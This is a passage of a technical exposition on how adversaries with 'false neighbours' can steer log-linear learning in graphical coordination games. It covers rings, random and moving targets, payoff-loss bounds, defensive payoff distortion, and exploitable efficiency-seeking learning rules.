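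Suppose everyone on a long ring plays x, and t adjacent players have a false neighbour each. These t players have t + 1 links, counting the two at the ends of the block, and each link contributes 1 + α to the potential. If the whole block switches to y, the two end links contribute nothing, the t − 1 links inside contribute 1 each, and so do the t false neighbours. The switch therefore raises the potential when

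2t − 1 > (1 + α)(t + 1), or α < (t − 2)/(t + 1).

Three adjacent targets are enough if α is below 1/4, five if it is below 1/2, and ten if it is below 8/11, regardless of the ring's length. If the adversary targets all n players, there are no end links, and the condition becomes 2n > (1 + α)n, or α < 1. The better computer in the dormitory has an α of exactly 1, so a false neighbour for every student would only produce a tie.

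The block of five settles on y because switching to y meets less resistance than switching back. The first player to switch gives up 2(1 + α) and gets 1 from the false neighbour, a loss of 1 + 2α. The others can then follow at no loss. To switch back, four players in turn must each lose 1 − α, after which the fifth can follow at no loss. With α = 0.25, the resistance is 1.5 for switching to y and 3 for switching back.

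Brown and colleagues give the general condition. All-x is the only stochastically stable state exactly when every group of players T satisfies

α > (targets in T − links from T to other players) / (links with at least one end in T).

A group can therefore switch to y only if it has more false neighbours than links to the outside. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, a five-by-five block has 25 players and 20 outside links, so even 25 false neighbours succeed only if α is below 1/12. The condition is exact but hard to check on an irregular network, because the number of groups to check grows exponentially with the number of players.

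A fixed adversary with k false neighbours on a network of E links can bring everyone to y only if α is below k/E. For example, 40 people who all meet one another have 780 links, so even an adversary that gives each of them a false neighbour can succeed only if α is below about 0.05.

### Fixed, random and moving targets

An adversary with few false neighbours has to choose between converting a small group at higher values of α and converting more players only at lower values. On a ring of 40 players, targeting ten adjacent players can switch those ten to y at any α below 8/11, but not the other thirty. Spacing the ten targets evenly can switch the whole ring to y, but only if α is below 1/4. Brown and colleagues show that, in general, k fixed targets can convert a ring of n players if α is below k/n.

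They also study adversaries who keep changing their targets. A random adversary picks k new targets at every step, and a moving adversary chooses them after seeing what everyone is playing. The table gives the value of α below which each can bring a ring of 40 players to y.

| False neighbours | Fixed, evenly spread | Random | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
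| 3 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 39 | 0.975 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The random adversary's threshold is the same for any number of false neighbours from 1 to 39. A revising player may or may not be a target at that moment, and neither probability shrinks as β grows. Switching to y therefore has the resistance it would have with a false neighbour, while switching to x has the resistance it would have without one. On a ring, the resistance is 1 + 2α for leaving all-x and 2 for leaving all-y. Every later step has zero resistance if α is below 1, so y is selected when 1 + 2α < 2. Brown and colleagues prove that the threshold is independent of k on every network, but they calculate its value only for rings.

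This independence holds only in the limit. Multiplying the ratios between neighbouring states, as for the six hunters, gives the following approximation for a ring when β is large:

μ(all y) / μ(all x) ≈ [k / (n − k)]^(n−1) × exp(β(1 − 2α)).

With ten players and α = 0.25, five false neighbours make the first factor 1, so y gets more time than x. With a single false neighbour, the first factor is about one in 390 million, and y gets more time only if β is above about 39.5. At that noise level, the first switch away from all-x would take more than 10²⁶ revisions on average.

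A moving adversary gains most from a third false neighbour. When some players have switched to x, two false neighbours can protect the y-players on either side of the x-group, while the third brings a player inside the group back to y. The move from all-y to all-x then has a resistance of 2 for the first player and 1 − α for each of the next n − 2, while the reverse move still has a resistance of 1 + 2α. The total resistances are equal at α = (n − 1)/n. These thresholds for moving targets are proved only for rings.

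Brown and colleagues also simulated ten players on a ring with β = 2, starting from all-x, and measured how long the players took to first reach all-y under each adversary. With few false neighbours and a large α, the moving adversary was at least ten times as fast as the others. Otherwise, the thresholds predicted the times poorly, and the difference between fixed and random targets was often hard to see.

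### How much payoff an adversary can destroy

An adversary can do more harm than it would by bringing everyone to y. In *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019) let the false neighbours promote either action and look for the stochastically stable state with the lowest total payoff. Their adversaries differ in whether they know the network and whether they can move their false neighbours in response to play. An adversary who doesn't know the network and can't move its false neighbours chooses only how many to use, so the calculation assumes the least harmful placement.

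For long rings with α = 0.5, their formulas give these worst-case losses, as shares of the total payoff at all-x:

| Share of players targeted | Fixed, network unknown | Fixed, network known | Moving, network unknown | Moving, network known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 25% | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| 50% | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 47.6% |
| 75% | 16.7% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 47.6% |
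| 100% | 33.3% | 47.6% | 33.3% | 47.6% |

Bringing everyone to y costs the players a third of their payoff. To destroy 47.6 percent, the adversary creates a repeating pattern of five y-players followed by two x-players. Of the seven links in each repetition, two join players who do not match and pay nothing. A fixed adversary needs six false neighbours for every seven players, including one who promotes x to keep the two x-players from switching. A moving adversary needs only two. (With α at exactly 0.5, some of these patterns tie with other states, and the measure counts the worst of them.)

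The ability to move helps the adversary more than knowledge of the network does when its budget is small, but less when its budget is large. Paarporn and colleagues prove that on long rings the change occurs where the share of targeted players equals α.

The proofs cover only rings, although the results for adversaries who do not know the network extend to rings where each player has k neighbours on each side. Such an adversary can do no damage there if α is at least 1/k, so extra local links help protect the network.

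When targets are fixed, the potential also implies that k false neighbours can reduce the players' total payoff by at most 2k on any network. A state can replace all-x only if the false neighbours who promote y make up for the potential lost on real links, and each of them adds at most 1. The lost potential is therefore at most k, and the lost payoff is at most twice that because both players on a link receive its payoff. There is no such limit when targets can move, since three false neighbours can then convert a ring of any size if α is below (n − 1)/n.

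### Changing the payoffs as a defence

A system's operator can make x harder to dislodge by programming the players to act as if x's advantage were larger than it is. Paarporn and colleagues show in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* that this protects against one kind of attack but increases the damage from another.

In a broad attack, every player gets one false neighbour, and the adversary decides which action each of them promotes. In a focused attack, the adversary forces some of the players to commit to an action for good. With a true advantage of 0.25, the worst losses over all connected networks are:

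| Advantage the players act on | Broad attack | Focused attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the true value) | 60% | 0% |
| Just above 0.5 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 37.5% |
| Just above 1.5 | 0% | 50% |

For focused attacks, the loss is relative to the best outcome still possible given the committed players.

The 60 percent loss occurs with three players in a row. The adversary promotes x to one end player and y to the other two, and each player follows their false neighbour. Only one of the two links then matches, and it yields a payoff of 1 instead of 1.25.

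Exaggerating the advantage of x can backfire. Suppose a player has three neighbours, two committed to y and one to x. Choosing y gives two matches worth 1 each, while choosing x gives one match worth 1.25. A player who acts on the true advantage of 0.25 chooses y, but one who acts on an advantage above 1 chooses x and loses 37.5 percent of the possible payoff. This loss can occur without an adversary, because the committed neighbours could be loyal customers of a product. An operator who exaggerates the advantage to protect against false neighbours therefore risks this loss even when nobody attacks.

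Randomizing improves the trade-off if the adversary must commit to an attack before learning which advantage the players will act on. Suppose the operator uses the true advantage with probability 1/3 and a value just above 1.5 with probability 2/3. The worst expected loss is then 20 percent from a broad attack and about 33 percent from a focused one. With a fixed value of 1, the worst loss from a broad attack is also 20 percent, but a focused attack raises it to 37.5 percent. Paarporn and colleagues find that mixing more values reduces the losses further, but they do not know how low the losses can go.

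### Preparing for the wrong adversary

An operator who designs the network may not know what the adversary wants. Collins and Brown (2020), in *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games*, compare a malicious adversary, who wants to reduce the total payoff, with an advertiser, who wants as many players as possible to choose y. In their model, choosing y lowers a player's own payoff by a small amount p, and the adversary can attach several false neighbours to the same player.

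They assume that all players in a connected part of the network choose the same action. A part with m links and n players then switches to y once it has at least αm + pn false neighbours. Suppose the operator has 200 players and 100 links to place, with α = 0.5 and p = 0.1, so the highest total payoff is 300. The adversary has 70 false neighbours.

| Design | Loss to a malicious adversary | Loss to an advertiser |
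|---|---|---|
| 100 separate pairs | 84 | 84 |
| One line of 101 players, the rest unconnected | 111 | 111 |
| One dense group of 15 players, the rest unconnected | 103.3 | 7 |

An adversary needs 52 false neighbours to convert the dense group. A malicious adversary converts it because it contains all the links. An advertiser would gain only 15 players that way, so it prefers to convert 70 unconnected players, who do little harm by playing y. Of these three designs, separate pairs are therefore the best defence against a malicious adversary, and the dense group is the best defence against an advertiser. An operator who prepares for a malicious adversary but faces an advertiser loses 84 instead of 7. An operator who makes the opposite mistake loses 103.3 instead of 84, a much smaller increase.

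If the adversary is weaker, the operator hardly needs to know its motive. Converting the line takes 61 false neighbours, so an adversary of either type with only 55 is limited to unconnected players and causes a loss of 5.5. Collins and Brown prove that when the adversary is too weak to convert the line, the relative loss from preparing for a malicious adversary but meeting an advertiser shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is now the total number of links. All their results assume twice as many players as links.

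### Games without a potential

Once targets move or payoffs change with the history of play, there is usually no potential to maximize. In *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments*, Collins, Hines and colleagues (2021) instead compare the changing game with a simpler, fixed potential game. Suppose the fixed game selects all-x, and x is always at least as attractive in the changing game as in the fixed one, while y is at most as attractive. They prove that under the logit rule, players are then at least as likely to be at all-x in the changing game as in the fixed one at every moment, so all-x is stochastically stable in the changing game too.

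Applied to false neighbours, the theorem gives a guarantee that holds whatever the adversary knows and however it moves. The comparison is with a fixed game in which every player always has a false neighbour. On a ring, that game selects all-x if α is above 1, so no adversary limited to one false neighbour per player can prevent all-x from being selected. The same argument works on any network where all-x would still be selected if every player were permanently targeted. *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (2022) extends the comparison to other revision rules, including best replies.

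Collins and colleagues apply their theorem to an epidemic. Taking precautions pays q + I for each neighbour who also takes them, where I is the infected share of the population, and ignoring the epidemic pays 1 for each neighbour who also ignores it. Precautions reduce infection, which in turn makes them less attractive. If people recover at rate r and the infection rate is b when everyone is careful, I eventually stays at or above 1 − r/b, so the theorem guarantees that precautions are selected if q > r/b. (The paper's own condition, q + r/b > 1, mistakenly uses the lower bound's healthy share, r/b, as the infected share.)

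Other work replaces false neighbours with real players who follow a different rule. Jaleel, Abbas and Shamma (2019), in *Robustness of Stochastic Learning Dynamics to Player Heterogeneity in Games*, found that a single such player can significantly change the whole population's long-run behaviour. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* examines this problem for a rule that maximizes total payoff in many games without a potential function.

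Under this rule, each player remembers a usual action and payoff and is either content or discontent. Content players nearly always repeat their action, but usually become discontent if their payoff changes. Discontent players try actions at random and accept one with payoff u with probability ε^(b(1−u)), where u is between 0 and 1 and b is at most 1. They are more likely to accept actions with higher payoffs, so the players spend most of their time where their total payoff is highest. This is guaranteed only if every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

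The following prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement, and the rule selects A for both players (row's payoff is listed first):

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| Row plays B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If the row player stubbornly plays A, the column player learns to play B, and the total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8. If one player always acts at random, the others end up discontent and never settle. A selfish player can do better than a stubborn or random one. If the column player uses b = 1/2 and the row player uses b = 1, the process gives the row player's payoff twice the weight and selects B for row and A for column, because 2 × 0.8 + 0 is more than 2 × 0.5 + 0.5.

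No other rule of this kind can avoid the problem in every game if players see only their own past actions and payoffs. Suppose a rule always maximizes the players' total payoff. The row player can follow it but treat payoffs of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as if they were 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. The total then appears to be 0.9 when row plays B and column plays A, and only 0.52 when both play A. The rule therefore leads to the outcome that gives the row player 0.8, and the column player cannot detect the distortion. The proof shows that every such rule can be exploited in some game, though not necessarily in every game. It leaves open whether players who can communicate could protect themselves.
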